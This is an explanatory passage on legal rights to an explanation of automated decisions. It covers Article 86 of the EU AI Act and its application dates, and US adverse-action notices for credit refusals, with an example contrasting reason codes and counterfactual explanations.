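Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, it covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists recruitment and credit scoring among its high-risk uses. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's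 role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't mention advice on getting a better result. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, BEUC (2026) argues on behalf of European consumer groups that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate date. But an amending law signed in July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, including the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. A company could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until then, while an applicant could reply that the legislators left its date unchanged. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly.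 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

In the United States, lenders that refuse credit have to send an adverse-action notice with their main reasons. As Barocas and colleagues described the rules in 2019, lenders had to give their actual reasons and could not omit any principal reason, though in practice they listed no more than four. They did not have to explain how a factor had counted against the applicant, so a notice could say "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

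The official guidance suggested that lenders find these reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average, either among people who had barely qualified or among all applicants, and reporting the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income, where the average is 12, and 3 points for length of employment, where the average is 15. The notice would list length of employment first, even if 2 more points for income would have been enough for approval. A counterfactual would more likely mention income.

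Congress also wanted these notices to educate consumers, and some scholars have suggested that counterfactuals could do that. But a lender that reported only the changes an applicant could make might leave out a principal reason for its decision. Barocas and colleagues note that the notices come from an anti-discrimination law, and that the features people cannot change may be the ones a notice should highlight.
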